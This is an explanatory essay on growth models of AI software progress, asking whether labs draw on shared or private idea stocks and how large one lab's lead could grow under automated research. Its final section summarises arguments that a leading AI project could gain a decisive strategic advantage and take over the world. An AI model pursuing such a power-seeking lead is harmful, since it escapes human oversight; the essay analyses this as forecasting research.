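# Shared and lab-specific knowledge in models of AI software progress

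## How growth models treat ideas, and why AI labs may not fit

Economic growth theory tries to explain why output per person keeps rising over decades. Its modern models attribute long-run growth to ideas, meaning instructions for making better use of existing resources, and represent all the world's ideas as one quantity, the idea stock, written A. In recent years, economists and forecasters have used these models to describe progress in AI software, which consists of the algorithms, data and training methods that let a developer get more capability from the same computing power (compute). They want to know how fast AI software could improve under automated research, when AI systems do most of the thinking in AI research.

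Models of AI software progress that borrow from growth models mostly keep the assumption of a single shared stock of ideas. But leading AI labs such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind keep much of what they learn to themselves, so each may be working from its own stock. The difference matters a good deal for whether one lab can pull ahead once AI does its research.

### Nonrival, and sometimes excludable

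Developers train language models on web text that contains many duplicated passages. Removing them is one of the easy early gains that Tadepalli (2026) lists in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. Once one team knows this technique, a thousand others can use it too without taking it away from the first. By contrast, a computer chip running one lab's experiment cannot run another lab's at the same time. In *Endogenous Technological Change*, Romer (1990) calls goods like the chip rival and goods like the technique nonrival.

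Excludability is a separate property from nonrivalry. A good is excludable if its owner can keep others from using it, and Romer points out that this depends on both technology and law. His example is program code, which an owner can protect with a ban on copying or with encryption. The team that first removed duplicates could likewise have kept the method secret. The idea would have been just as nonrival, but every competitor would have had to rediscover it. Nonrivalry makes it feasible for everyone to use an idea at once, but this does not always happen. Jones (2019), in *Paul Romer*, gives two reasons: patents can block a use, and people can forget an idea, as they forgot the concrete of ancient Rome.

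Romer first supposed that each researcher has access to some portion of the stock of knowledge, and that the researcher's output of new designs is proportional to that portion multiplied by the researcher's skill. He then assumed that researchers have "free access to the entire stock of knowledge", while noting that one could make other assumptions about secrecy and property rights. Patents made free access a natural assumption, because the holder of a patent on a widget can stop others from making widgets but cannot stop them from studying the patent and learning something that helps them design a different product. Romer's model therefore lets owners fully exclude others from using an idea in production, but not at all from using it in research.

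A lab that keeps a training method secret prevents its rivals from using the method in their products and from building on it in their research. Models of AI labs may therefore need to include research knowledge that can be kept from others, which Romer left out for convenience.

### The Jones equation

Romer's equation implied that more researchers would mean faster growth. During the twentieth century the number of researchers rose enormously and growth did not speed up. In 1995 the economist Charles Jones proposed a change that accounts for this, and most models of AI software progress use his version:

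dA/dt = θ A^φ R^λ

The left side is the speed at which the idea stock, A, grows, and the constant θ only sets the scale. For AI, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines A as the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. A doubles when a developer can train an equally capable model with half the compute. On one simple measure, the training time needed to match GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, A grew about 700-fold between 2019 and 2026. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by A.

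R is research effort. Economists who study countries usually measure it by counting researchers. Cunningham and colleagues combine human researchers, compute for experiments, and compute for running AI systems that do research. It is unclear how well these inputs can replace one another. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) used data on four leading AI firms from 2014 to 2024 and got opposite answers from two models. In the first, labour and compute replace each other easily. In the second, which allows for experiments that grow along with the largest AI models, they hardly replace each other.

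The exponent λ reflects the penalty for working in parallel. Doubling research effort doubles the speed of progress if λ is 1, but increases it by only 41% if λ is 0.5. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) explains the penalty through nonrivalry: when two teams write down the same algorithm, the second copy is worth almost nothing. He also doubts that λ can stay constant as effort grows without limit, since some experiments depend on the results of earlier ones.

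The exponent φ captures what past discoveries do to the search for new ones. A positive φ means that they help. A negative φ means that they get in the way, because the easy finds are gone. Dividing the equation by A gives the growth rate:

(1/A) dA/dt = θ R^λ A^(−β), where β = 1 − φ

β measures how quickly proportional improvements get harder to find. If β is 1, each doubling of A halves the growth rate that a fixed research effort can deliver. Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, puts β at roughly 3 for the US economy, taking λ as 1, and at about 0.2 for the density of transistors on computer chips. Even that low figure has a cost: by the end of the four decades he looks at, chipmakers needed 18 times the research effort of the early 1970s to double density. AI researchers have used up some easy gains of their own. Nobody can remove the same duplicates twice, and Tadepalli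 adds the one-off correction that developers made to the balance between model size and training data.

Models with a positive β are called semi-endogenous growth models. In these models, steady progress requires ever more research effort. The ratio r = λ/β, known as the returns to research, is the number of times the idea stock doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. If λ is 1, Jones's figures imply an r of 5 for chip density and one third for the US economy.

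*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) explains what r means for automated research. Suppose that AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and that better software raises the effective number of AI researchers in proportion to A. Then R equals a constant times A, and substituting this into the equation makes the growth rate proportional to A^(λ−β). As A rises, the growth rate therefore rises if λ exceeds β, meaning r is above 1, and falls if r is below 1. Published ranges of r for AI include values on both sides of 1.

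This derivation doesn't specify whose A it is, and Chan and colleagues write a single A with no label for the lab. *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation could affect the economy, likewise has one level of software efficiency, with total research investment as the input. In *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation*, the economist Phil Trammell observes that forecasters in the effective altruism community, who built several of the best-known AI models, have almost always chosen semi-endogenous growth models, and he worries that they rely on them too heavily. A rival school of growth theorists holds that steady research effort on any one product yields steady exponential improvement, and that a growing population of researchers spreads across more products.

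### When a single stock is a fair assumption

The assumption that ideas are shared is fair for a whole economy over decades. Jones warns against fitting the equation to one country at a time, because nobody thinks that Luxembourg grows only through its own researchers' ideas. Essentially all countries eventually benefit from ideas found anywhere.

Some countries may benefit from new ideas late, but at ordinary growth rates the delay makes little difference. US income per person has grown by around 2% a year for 150 years. At that pace, a country that gets every idea two years late is about 4% poorer than the leader but grows just as fast, so an economist with seventy years of data can ignore the gap.

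The same delay matters more in AI software. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls to a third each year. At that rate, a lab that gets every idea two years late would need nine times the leader's compute to match it, and a lab six months late would need 1.7 times as much.

AI labs differ from the economies in growth models in two ways besides the timescale. First, a small country like Luxembourg does so little of the world's research that the world's stock of ideas hardly depends on it, whereas a leading AI lab may do a large share of the research in its field. The lab also gains or loses a lot depending on whether the rest of that research reaches it. Second, automation gives new ideas another way to affect later research. In Jones's model of an economy, they do so only through A^φ. In a lab staffed by AI systems, a software improvement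 also raises R, since the lab can run more or better AI researchers on the same chips. If the lab keeps the improvement private, only its own R goes up.

*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026), which models how developers with small budgets catch up with the frontier, assumes that algorithmic progress benefits every developer and acknowledges that this shared stock of ideas is a simplification. According to *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), the assumption would hold exactly only if every lab published its findings immediately. In practice, labs release their findings late and leave things out. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) splits technical progress into advances that the whole field shares and technology specific to one developer, which is closer to how the industry looks from outside.

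### What a lab may know that others do not

"Private knowledge" covers several different things. Chan and colleagues count improvements in data, algorithms, code and research processes as software advances. When studying one lab's lead over others, it helps to sort such knowledge by how it would spread if it left the lab.

Some of a lab's knowledge is unpublished but very easy to copy. "Remove the duplicates from your training text" is a complete instruction, and a competent rival could act on it the same week. In March 2025, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, spoke of "$100 million secrets that are a few lines of code" at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank (*CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*). He named none of them, and he was asking for government help against industrial espionage, which gave him a reason to stress how exposed such secrets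 are. Still, older tricks that are now public show that valuable ideas can be short enough to leak in a sentence. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) reports that labs increasingly leave such ideas unpublished for commercial reasons.

Negative results are a less obvious case. If a lab uses a month of compute to learn that an approach fails at large scale, a rival that doesn't know this may use the same amount repeating the work. One such result fits in a sentence, but a lab's whole record of failures does not, and an employee who leaves will remember only part of it. In the equation, secrecy about failures works like a lower λ for the whole industry, since more of the total effort goes into repeating work.

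Data and training environments cannot leak by word of mouth. A training environment is a set of practice tasks with an automatic check, on which a model learns by trial and error. A rival can learn what to build from a departing engineer, but still has to build thousands of tasks or pay someone else to do it. The files are still nonrival, so a thief who copies them gets nearly everything.

Code and infrastructure are also files, but another lab faces a further obstacle to using them, because they may not suit its systems. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* mentions innovations that fit only one firm's combination of models, hardware and agentic scaffolding (the software around a model that lets it use tools and carry out long tasks). Stolen code of this sort may be worth little to a lab with different chips.

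The remaining kind of knowledge is tacit know-how, the skill in people, teams and working systems that a written description does not transfer. An example is the ability to judge which small experiment will still hold at a thousand times the scale. Romer makes the comparison with the ability to add: a design costs almost nothing to copy, but training a second person to add costs as much as training the first. Strictly speaking, he would count such skill as human capital, a rival input that belongs with R and not with A. It moves when people move, and the law does little to stop it. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) notes that trade secret law does not extend to an employee's general knowledge, skill and experience. When an expert changes jobs, the old lab loses some of what the new one gains, whereas a lab whose algorithm leaks still has its own copy.

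Automated research could make skills now held by a few people easy to copy within a lab. Trammell points out that new copies of an AI researcher can start with identical weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and share code and experiment logs, with no years of training or onboarding. He also expects that AI researchers, unlike human ones, will not be tempted to leave and start a competitor. If so, know-how would spread faster within a lab but lose one of its main routes to competitors.

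### Whose past research enters a lab's equation

The question can now be put exactly. Tadepalli solves the Jones equation for the stock itself, and in the notation used here the result is:

A^β = A₀^β + βθ ∫ R^λ dt

Today's stock of ideas is a starting level, A₀, plus a running total of past research effort. The stock that a single lab i can draw on, A_i, depends on whose effort the integral includes. If every finding reaches every lab at once, the integral includes everyone's effort, universities included, and A_i is the same for all labs. If no findings get out, it includes only lab i's own effort, which adds to whatever was public when the secrecy began. Between these extremes, a lab builds on its own research plus some of its rivals', which arrives late and unevenly, probably starting with ideas that fit in a sentence and ending with know-how. Economists use the term "spillover" for a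 lab's gain from research that someone else paid for.

Chan and colleagues calculate that a single developer's compute could run an automated workforce equal to at least millions of top researchers. They then apply values of r from a study by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who measured research effort by counting everyone who had published in a given subfield. Those values describe a field in which people read each other's papers. Applying them to one lab working in secret requires assuming that the lab alone faces the same λ and β as the field, and that its automated workforce can make up for the research it used to get from outside.

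## What shared, private and partly shared idea stocks predict

A lab that does a quarter of the research in its field and reads everything the other labs publish would slow down if every lab stopped publishing, because it would have only its own effort left. Under the Jones equation, its pace would fall to (1/4)^λ of what it was, which is a quarter if λ is 1 and half if λ is 0.5. Automated research would have to make up this loss before the lab got further with secrecy than it would have with openness. But the lab would also stop giving its findings away, so it might be able to build a lead.

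How large a lead depends on whether labs draw on one stock, on separate ones or on stocks that leak.

"Lead" can also mean two things. The lead in ideas is the ratio of the leader's stock to the follower's, A_L/A_F. The lead in time is how long the follower needs to reach the leader's current stock. If both stocks grow at a steady rate g and the follower is τ years behind, the lead in ideas is e^(gτ). If A triples each year, g is about 1.1, and a six-month lead in time gives the 1.7-fold lead in ideas found earlier. If g were ten times as high, a six-month lead would give a 243-fold lead in ideas. These figures, like the other numbers worked out below, are illustrations and not estimates for any real lab.

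### One stock for all labs

With a single A for everyone, the labs' efforts add up:

dA/dt = θ A^φ (R_1 + R_2 + … + R_N)^λ

The lead in ideas is then always 1. Labs still differ in effective compute, A × K_i, where K_i is lab i's physical compute. Because A is the same for every lab, the ratio of two labs' effective compute is K_L/K_F regardless of software progress. A lab with three times its rival's chips has three times the effective compute, and a thousandfold improvement in algorithms would not change that ratio.

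That advantage, measured in time, shrinks as software progress speeds up. The lab with fewer chips reaches its rival's present level once A has tripled, which takes about a year at the current pace but would take a month if automated research tripled A every month. A shortage of compute for experiments would slow the growth of the common stock for every lab without changing the ratio between labs.

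Labs' relative amounts of compute can change, though. Cunningham and colleagues describe an economic feedback loop in which better AI raises output, which funds more chips and data. They note that "output" can be read as a single firm's revenue. With shared software, a lab could still pull ahead through this loop if a compute advantage brought in enough extra revenue to buy a growing share of the world's chips.

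The discussion so far has taken research effort as given, but sharing also changes how much a lab gains from research. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* compares private and shared knowledge in a model of three labs racing from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every domain. A lab that arrives earlier has a better chance of winning a commercial prize, but its research also adds to the risk of a catastrophe that would destroy every lab's stake. When each lab has its own frontier, all three put half their compute into capability research and finish in 18 months. When they publish everything immediately, no lab can get ahead, and each lab's research raises the risk on their shared frontier. Their preferred share of compute for capability research falls to 0.06%, and the race takes 69 months.

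The sizes of these effects depend heavily on the inputs. The model assumes a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed, and its author set the strength of the contest so that racing labs would choose the 50% share. Contributing research also has no downside for a lab except through its effect on timing and risk. The direction of the result holds more widely, because a lab has less reason to do research if it can't keep the findings to itself. A shared stock therefore prevents a software lead, but it may also grow more slowly than the equation implies for a fixed amount of effort.

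### Separate stocks and steady effort

If nothing gets out, each lab has its own equation:

dA_i/dt = θ A_i^φ R_i^λ

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* uses this form, with a separate stock for each firm and no term for rivals' findings. For a lab whose effort stays constant, the solution given earlier simplifies to:

A_i(t)^β = A_i(0)^β + βθ R_i^λ t

Two labs with equal effort add the same amount to A^β each year, so their starting stocks matter less and less. Suppose β is 1, the leader starts at 2 and the follower at 1, and each adds 1 a year. The leader has 2 times as many ideas as the follower at the start, 1.5 times as many after a year and 1.11 times as many after eight years, when the leader has 10 and the follower 9. The leader stays one year ahead.

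If both labs expand their research at the same pace, the lead in time also shrinks, because the leader's surplus of A^β stays fixed and a larger research team needs less time to produce that amount. Most of AI's history so far resembles this case, with research teams growing fast and people doing nearly all the thinking. In those conditions, a private discovery gives a lab a head start that shrinks over time, even if nobody ever copies it.

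The leader keeps its lead in ideas only if it keeps putting in more effort than the follower. If it puts in k times the follower's effort every year, the effect of their starting stocks fades and the ratio of their idea stocks, A_L/A_F, tends to k^(λ/β), or k^r. For example, if r is 1, a lab that does twice as much research every year ends up with twice as many ideas.

The same formula shows how much progress labs lose by duplicating research. Suppose N equal labs pool their stocks and their effort. The pool has N times the effort of one lab, so in the long run its stock is N^r times what each lab would reach alone. For four labs, that is a factor of 4 if r is 1, and 1.6 if r is one third, which is Jones's figure for the US economy. A lone lab also takes N^λ times as long as the pool to get from the same starting stock to any given level. Four labs working in secret need four years to do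 what the pool does in one year if λ is 1, and two years if λ is 0.5. The loss is smaller when λ is low because researchers in the pool then interfere with each other more.

N^r measures what labs would have gained by pooling from the beginning. The gain from merging later depends on how much their discoveries overlap, which a single number for A does not show. Two labs with A = 10 may have found the same things or different ones. If they found the same things, pooling adds nothing today and only prevents future repetition. If their discoveries do not overlap at all and λ is 1, merging immediately raises the stock to N^r times what each lab had. Because discoveries can differ, a leading lab may also have something to learn from a lab behind it.

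### Separate stocks and automated research

When AI systems do the research on a fixed number of chips, R_i is proportional to K_i × A_i. If θ absorbs the constants, including K_i, the private equation becomes:

dA_i/dt = θ A_i^p, where p = φ + λ

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) derives the same exponent, written as 1 + λ − β. Growth accelerates when p is above 1, which is equivalent to the earlier condition that r is above 1. At p = 1, the growth rate stays constant.

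Research effort may not rise in proportion to A. The assumption that it does treats doubling the number of AI researchers as equivalent to making them twice as good. Tadepalli objects that some number of first-year computer science students would then do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. If more copies of a mediocre researcher add little, p is lower than φ + λ. Ord sees the same limitation, and calls the process a "labour explosion" because A measures efficiency. But he treats the model as something like a lower bound, because a lab could also use its AI systems to make their successors more intelligent. Tadepalli's objection would lower p and Ord's would raise it, but neither measures by how much.

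If two labs have the same chips and obey the same equation, the one that starts slightly ahead keeps the same lead in time. Ord's formula for the time a lab needs to reach a given stock adds up the time for each small step, and the step from A to A + dA takes dA divided by the speed at that point. The follower has to make every step that the leader makes, plus those between its own starting stock and the leader's, so it reaches each level late by the same amount. This holds for any growth equation in which speed depends only on the lab's own A, even if growth accelerates.

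The lead in ideas behaves differently. If θ = 1, the leader starts at A = 1 and the follower is 0.1 years (a little over five weeks) behind, then the leader's idea stock is A = (1 − t/2)^(−2) for p = 1.5 and A = (1 + t/2)^2 for p = 0.5. In both cases, the follower traces the same curve 0.1 years later.

| Years from start | Lead in ideas, p = 0.5 | Lead in ideas, p = 1 | Lead in ideas, p = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
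| 0 | 1.11 | 1.11 | 1.10 |
| 1 | 1.07 | 1.11 | 1.21 |
| 1.9 | 1.05 | 1.11 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 1.02 | 1.11 | no value: A becomes infinite at 2 years |

At 1.9 years in the right-hand column, the leader's stock is 400 and the follower's is 100. Five weeks later the follower reaches 400, but by then the leader's stock in the model is infinite. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) applies the same arithmetic to national economies. If the United States and Britain both grow exponentially at the same rate, an eightfold difference in GDP stays eightfold, but if both follow the same faster-than-exponential curve, the ratio keeps growing.

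A lead can widen without infinite growth. Ord points out that if dA/dt equals A log(A), growth accelerates forever without becoming infinite at any date. If the leader starts at A = 2.72 and a follower stays 0.1 years behind, the leader's A is 1.10 times the follower's at first and 6.8 times after three years.

Nobody expects the right-hand column to hold to the end. At 1.9 years the leader's software doubles in efficiency every 13 days. Ord stresses the generation time, which is the time from one better AI system to the next one it helps to build. Growth can approach infinity only if the generation time shrinks towards zero, and training runs and experiments take time. If these delays capped growth at the rate reached at 1.9 years, the lead in ideas would level off at 7.4. If software later reached an upper limit on what the chips could do, the follower would reach it five weeks after the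 leader and the lead would vanish. The lead therefore grows "without limit" only in the equation. For actual labs, p above 1 implies a lead that widens for as long as acceleration lasts, and the practical question is what the leader can do in that time.

### What unequal chips and scarce experiments change

The comparison so far gave both labs the same compute. The result for p above 1 is very sensitive to this assumption, because at the start of a run a small advantage in compute can outweigh the leader's five-week lead from private ideas. Suppose p is still 1.5 and λ is 1, so that a lab with twice the compute moves twice as fast from any given stock. With equal compute, the leader reaches the point where the model breaks down in 2 years and the follower in 2.1. If the follower has 5% more compute, both labs reach that point at the same time. If it has 10% more, it catches up after one year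 and then pulls ahead.

The later a follower adds compute, the more it needs to catch the leader. After 1.9 years the leader has 0.1 years to go and the follower 0.2, so the follower would have to double its compute suddenly just to tie. With these values, a follower with k times the leader's compute wins if the leader's current lead in ideas is less than k². Rivals could also pool their resources. Forethought observes that a country with a quarter of world GDP could not outgrow the rest if the other three quarters traded as a bloc. By the same logic, three followers, each with as many chips as the leader, would overtake it if they pooled everything, unless its lead in ideas was already ninefold.

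When p is below 1, a head start fades but a difference in compute has a permanent effect. If one lab has k times the chips of another, its stock of ideas tends to k^(r/(1−r)) times the other's. For r = 0.5, a lab with twice the chips ends up with twice the ideas, and therefore four times the effective compute. For r = 0.8, it ends up with 16 times the ideas. At p = 1, the stocks of two labs with unequal compute grow at different constant rates, so the ratio between them rises exponentially. A large private lead is therefore possible even with a modest r, but it has to come from chips.

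These results assume that each lab's chips stay fixed. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* instead assumes that compute doubles every six months and that quadrupling research compute only doubles the pace of progress from a given level. Under those assumptions, a lab that puts half as much of its compute into research arrives after 22.1 months instead of 18. Growth in compute limits the delay, because the slower lab reaches the hard stages later, when it has more chips.

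A lab also needs chips for experiments, and extra AI researchers may not be able to make up for a lack of them. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* works out what this does to automated research at fixed compute:

- If thinking can easily replace experiments, p is φ + λ, as above.
- If research effort is a fixed-weight mixture in which experimental compute has weight γ, p falls to φ + (1 − γ)λ.
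- If thinking cannot replace experiments, research effort approaches a ceiling that depends on the lab's chips, however many AI researchers it runs. Growth can then accelerate only if φ itself is above 1, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

When φ is 0.5, λ is 1 and γ is 0.5, the mixture lowers p from 1.5 to 1, and the widening lead in the table becomes constant. At the ceiling, automated labs end up in much the same position as labs with constant human effort. An early lead in ideas fades, and a lab with k times the chips for experiments ends up k^r times ahead.

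A bottleneck can also appear after progress has sped up. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of training that depends on two algorithms whose compute costs add up, where AI is good at improving only one. If each accounts for half the compute, even perfecting that one would at most double overall efficiency. They call the result a "growth spurt". During a spurt, p is above 1 and the leader extends its lead, but in this example the lead cannot exceed a factor of two, and the follower catches up once it reaches the same ceiling. How large a private lead can grow therefore depends on how many parts of the work AI can speed up, as well as on the value of p when research becomes automated.

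### Partly shared stocks

In practice, ideas leak, so those behind can copy technologies that the leader had to discover. Forethought finds this the most convincing of the four objections it considers to its argument about countries.

Write G for the logarithm of the lead in ideas, ln(A_L/A_F). Let g_L and g_F be the growth rates that each lab's own research delivers, and let the follower also close a fraction δ of the gap per year by learning from the leader. The leader's log stock then grows at g_L and the follower's at g_F + δG. Subtracting one from the other gives:

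dG/dt = g_L − g_F − δG

If the growth rates are steady, the gap moves towards G = (g_L − g_F)/δ, whatever its starting size. At that value, the follower catches up by learning from the leader as fast as the leader pulls ahead through its faster research.

In this example, g_F = 1.1 per year, so the follower's own research triples its stock annually, and g_L = 2.2, so the leader's research multiplies its stock by nine. The diffusion rate δ compounds continuously, like an interest rate. If the leader's stock stayed fixed and the follower only copied, the follower would close 86% of the gap in a year at δ = 2 and 39% at δ = 0.5.

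| Diffusion rate | Settled gap G | Lead in ideas | Lead in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| δ = 2 | 0.55 | 1.7 times | 3 months |
| δ = 0.5 | 2.2 | 9 times | 1 year |

Dividing G by 2.2 gives the lead in time, because a follower at a settled distance grows as fast as the leader. A leader whose own research is permanently twice as productive never gets more than three months ahead for δ = 2, or a year ahead for δ = 0.5. If that productivity comes from having twice the chips, the lead in effective compute is larger, at about 3.5 times for δ = 2 and 18 times for δ = 0.5. Anything that slows the leader's research, such as a shortage of chips for experiments, narrows the settled gap.

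The formula predicts a stable gap only while g_L is stable. If δ stays at 2 and g_F at 1.1 while the leader's rate doubles from 2.2 to 4.4 and again to 8.8, the lead in ideas approaches a factor of 1.7, then 5.2, then 47. If the leader keeps accelerating, no fixed δ can limit the gap. For any ceiling on G, g_L will eventually exceed g_F plus δ times that ceiling, and the gap will then grow past it.

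One might object that the follower accelerates too. Let both labs automate, with equal chips and p above 1. The leader's research is then faster only because its stock is larger, and for a small gap the difference g_L − g_F is about (p − 1) × g_L × G. Comparing this with δG shows that the gap shrinks while g_L is below δ/(p − 1) and widens afterwards. Since g_L rises without limit in this model, the gap always begins to widen eventually. How much this matters depends on when. Here is the run with p = 1.5 and a head start of 0.1 years again, now with leakage added:

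| Years from start | Leader's stock | Lead with no leakage | Lead with δ = 0.5 | Lead with δ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 1 | 4 | 1.21 | 1.12 | 1.03 |
| 1.9 | 400 | 4.0 | 1.9 | 1.04 |
| 1.99 | 40,000 | 121 | about 20 | 1.4 |

At δ = 2, the leader is only 4% ahead after its software has improved 400-fold. The gap eventually grows without limit, but only once software efficiency is doubling every day or two, and the model deserves little trust at that speed. At δ = 0.5, the lead at 1.9 years is roughly half what it would be without leakage. It is therefore mathematically correct that diffusion cannot stop an accelerating leader, but for a leader a few weeks ahead of a rival with equal chips, this matters in practice only when diffusion is slow.

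Followers fare worse here than in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, where small developers catch up in the long run as long as the whole field still shares some progress. That conclusion does not carry over to a leader whose private research keeps accelerating, because a small flow of shared ideas may then not be enough for followers to catch up.

The predicted gap depends heavily on whether δ would stay fixed. Automated labs might leak less, because AI researchers do not change employers. But a follower with its own AI researchers could also reconstruct a rival's methods faster from the same hints. If δ rose in proportion to the leader's growth rate, the gap would stay bounded however fast the leader went. Starting from δ = 2 at a growth rate of 2.2, the lead in ideas could never settle above a factor of three, even if the follower's own research produced nothing. Forethought says it does not know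 how strong diffusion would be after human-level AI arrives. It expects a lot of diffusion by default, partly because countries would want to trade with the leader, and thinks blocking it would take a large, coordinated effort. A lab guarding its algorithms has fewer people to coordinate than a government does, although it also has products to sell.

Leakage may instead follow a fixed delay, with a rival learning nothing for a set period and then everything. The leader's lead in time can never exceed that period, but its lead in ideas depends on how much its stock grows during the delay. With a delay of three months, the stock grows by a factor of 1.7 at a growth rate of 2.2 per year and by a factor of about 245 at a rate of 22. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) includes a similar delay in its model of competing AI firms, whose internal capabilities become observable and start to earn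 profits only after a deployment lag. A longer lag lets a firm build a larger lead before its rival responds, which makes it more tempting to break an agreement to slow down. A lab can lengthen this lag by keeping its strongest models in-house, even if it doesn't protect any single secret better.

### Labs as nodes in a network

A diffusion rate describes copying, but ideas can also help a rival indirectly by making its own search more productive. Growth models can represent this indirect effect. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) presents a semi-endogenous model of an economy whose research sectors form an innovation network. Research and automation in one sector make research in others more productive, as when better software helps engineers design chips.

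Automation strengthens two feedback loops in this network, a technological loop between sectors and an economic loop in which output funds more research. Growth becomes faster than exponential if the loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns to ideas. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, full automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere make growth infinite within six years. Davidson and his co-authors also find that bottlenecks do not overturn the result if the automation of further tasks advances fast enough.

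Cunningham and colleagues set out the test behind this. It uses a table with one row and one column for each stock that accumulates. The entry in row i and column j is the percentage by which additions to stock i rise when stock j rises by 1%. Growth accelerates if the table's dominant eigenvalue is above 1. The eigenvalue measures how strongly the whole system feeds back on itself, counting every route from one stock to another.

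The spillovers in this model run between sectors, and nothing in it separates one software company from another. But the mathematics would allow the nodes to be labs. The smallest case has two labs with equal chips:

dA_1/dt = θ A_1^a A_2^b and dA_2/dt = θ A_2^a A_1^b

Here a is the effect of a lab's own stock on its progress, including the work of its AI researchers, and b is the spillover from its rival. The dominant eigenvalue is a + b, so the two labs accelerate together if a + b is above 1. The ratio of their growth rates is (A_1/A_2)^(a−b−1), so the lead in ideas widens only if a − b is above 1. With a = 1.2 and b = 0.3, progress accelerates sharply while the leader's advantage shrinks. With a = 1.3 and b = 0.2, the sum is the same but the leader pulls away. Spillovers thus make an industry-wide explosion more likely and a breakaway by one lab less likely. An estimate of how fast the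 whole field would accelerate is therefore not enough to tell which lab would benefit.

If the nodes of the network model represented labs, the model would need to distinguish findings that are new to the field from findings that are new only to one lab. Otherwise it would count the same idea twice, because two AI labs work on much the same problems and part of what one learns repeats what the other already knows. Software research and chip research, by contrast, produce different things, and progress in one adds to progress in the other.

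The economic loop would also need changes. In a whole economy, higher output gives every sector more to spend, but a lab that releases a better model may take customers from its rivals and leave them with less money for chips. Some entries in the table could then be negative, and the standard results about dominant eigenvalues assume that none are. Getting the data is the larger obstacle. Five labs have twenty spillovers between them, one for each ordered pair. Estimating any of these would require observing what one lab knew, when another learned it, and how much faster the second lab's research went as a result.

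## Forecasting models with a leading lab

In late 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky debated on the blog *Overcoming Bias* whether a single AI project could outgrow the rest of the world. Yudkowsky thought it could, because once an AI was good enough to improve its own design, each improvement would help it find the next. The first project to get there might then need little from anyone else. Hanson expected progress to come from many projects that shared or traded their improvements. He argued that an intelligent system needs a lot of accumulated content, and that groups with common standards collect it faster than a project that starts from scratch on its own. Yudkowsky replied that AI systems with different designs can hardly use each other's content.

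Hanson's picture is close to a shared stock of ideas, and Yudkowsky's is a private stock with p above 1. Which of them is right about sharing today depends on what a lab would share. One lab cannot usefully insert another's trained weights into a model with a different architecture, but a training trick that can be described in a sentence can work in many labs, because they build similar models. Later forecasters modeled parts of this dispute, though few specified how much one lab learns from another.

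### Hoarding ideas while everything speeds up

Kokotajlo (2019) argues in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* that a leading project can extend its lead without innovating faster than all other projects combined. He was replying to critics of Yudkowsky, who often argued that no project could innovate that fast. In his toy model, each project either publishes an idea or hoards it, and can use its own hoard plus everything public. Suppose there are 90 public ideas, the leader has hoarded 10 more, and each of nine rivals has hoarded 8. The rivals hold 72 private ideas between them, but each can use only 98 ideas, against the leader's 100. A leader that hoards slightly faster than any single rival pulls further ahead of all of them. The model keeps each project's rate of innovation fixed, and Kokotajlo notes that the gap would grow faster if having more ideas also sped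 up research.

He wanted to know whether such a lead could give one project the ability to take over the world, which writers on AI strategy call a decisive strategic advantage. He judged that several times in the last 300 years, the strongest country could have defeated the whole world of 30 years earlier in a war. If AI progress ran 10 to 100 times as fast as the Industrial Revolution, 30 years of progress would take 0.3 to 3 years. He put the chance that one project gets far enough ahead at 30% or more. The 30-year figure is based largely on the history of fleets and air forces, and it isn't tied to a particular amount of AI capability.

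In this argument, a lab's lead shrinks when people leak its ideas, spies steal them, or rivals copy the products it sells. Pressure to earn money early makes a lab sell sooner. Rivals can also form a coalition that shares research among its members and shuts the leader out, although Kokotajlo thinks this would be harder for AI research than for trade. Secrecy lengthens a lead, as do investors who will fund a lab for years without profits and the boost that a larger stock of knowledge gives to further research.

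Kokotajlo expected the lengthening forces to become relatively stronger, because people would leak only a little more per year than before while ideas would arrive 10 to 100 times as fast. He points out that the Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to build a bomb. However, the Soviets spent much of that time producing plutonium, so the closest parallel is a lab that has the recipe but lacks the chips.

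In his illustrative scenario, the leader starts a year ahead, and leaks cut its lead to six months midway through. He equates those six months with 15 to 150 years of the Industrial Revolution. But at 10 to 100 times that era's pace, six months corresponds to 5 to 50 years, so the lead would meet his 30-year threshold only if progress were at least 60 times as fast.

He later found a larger problem with the argument. If the leader discovers only 10% of its new ideas in-house and gets the other 90% from public research, then faster public research speeds up the follower too. He compared the two projects to cars with the same strong wind behind them. The distance between them grows slightly, but the second car takes much less time to cover it.

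His example of a 3-year lead shows the strength of this effect. One unit here is the amount that public research finds in a year at the old pace, so a follower three years behind lacks three units. If public research becomes ten times as fast, the follower receives ten units a year and could gain the missing three in 3.6 months. The leader's own discoveries add only 1.1 units a year to the gap. To be three years ahead again, the leader would need a gap of 30 units, which would take 24 years even if the follower discovered nothing itself. Kokotajlo concluded that holding a 3-year lead through such a speed-up would be almost as hard as stretching a 3-year lead to 30 years during the twentieth century.

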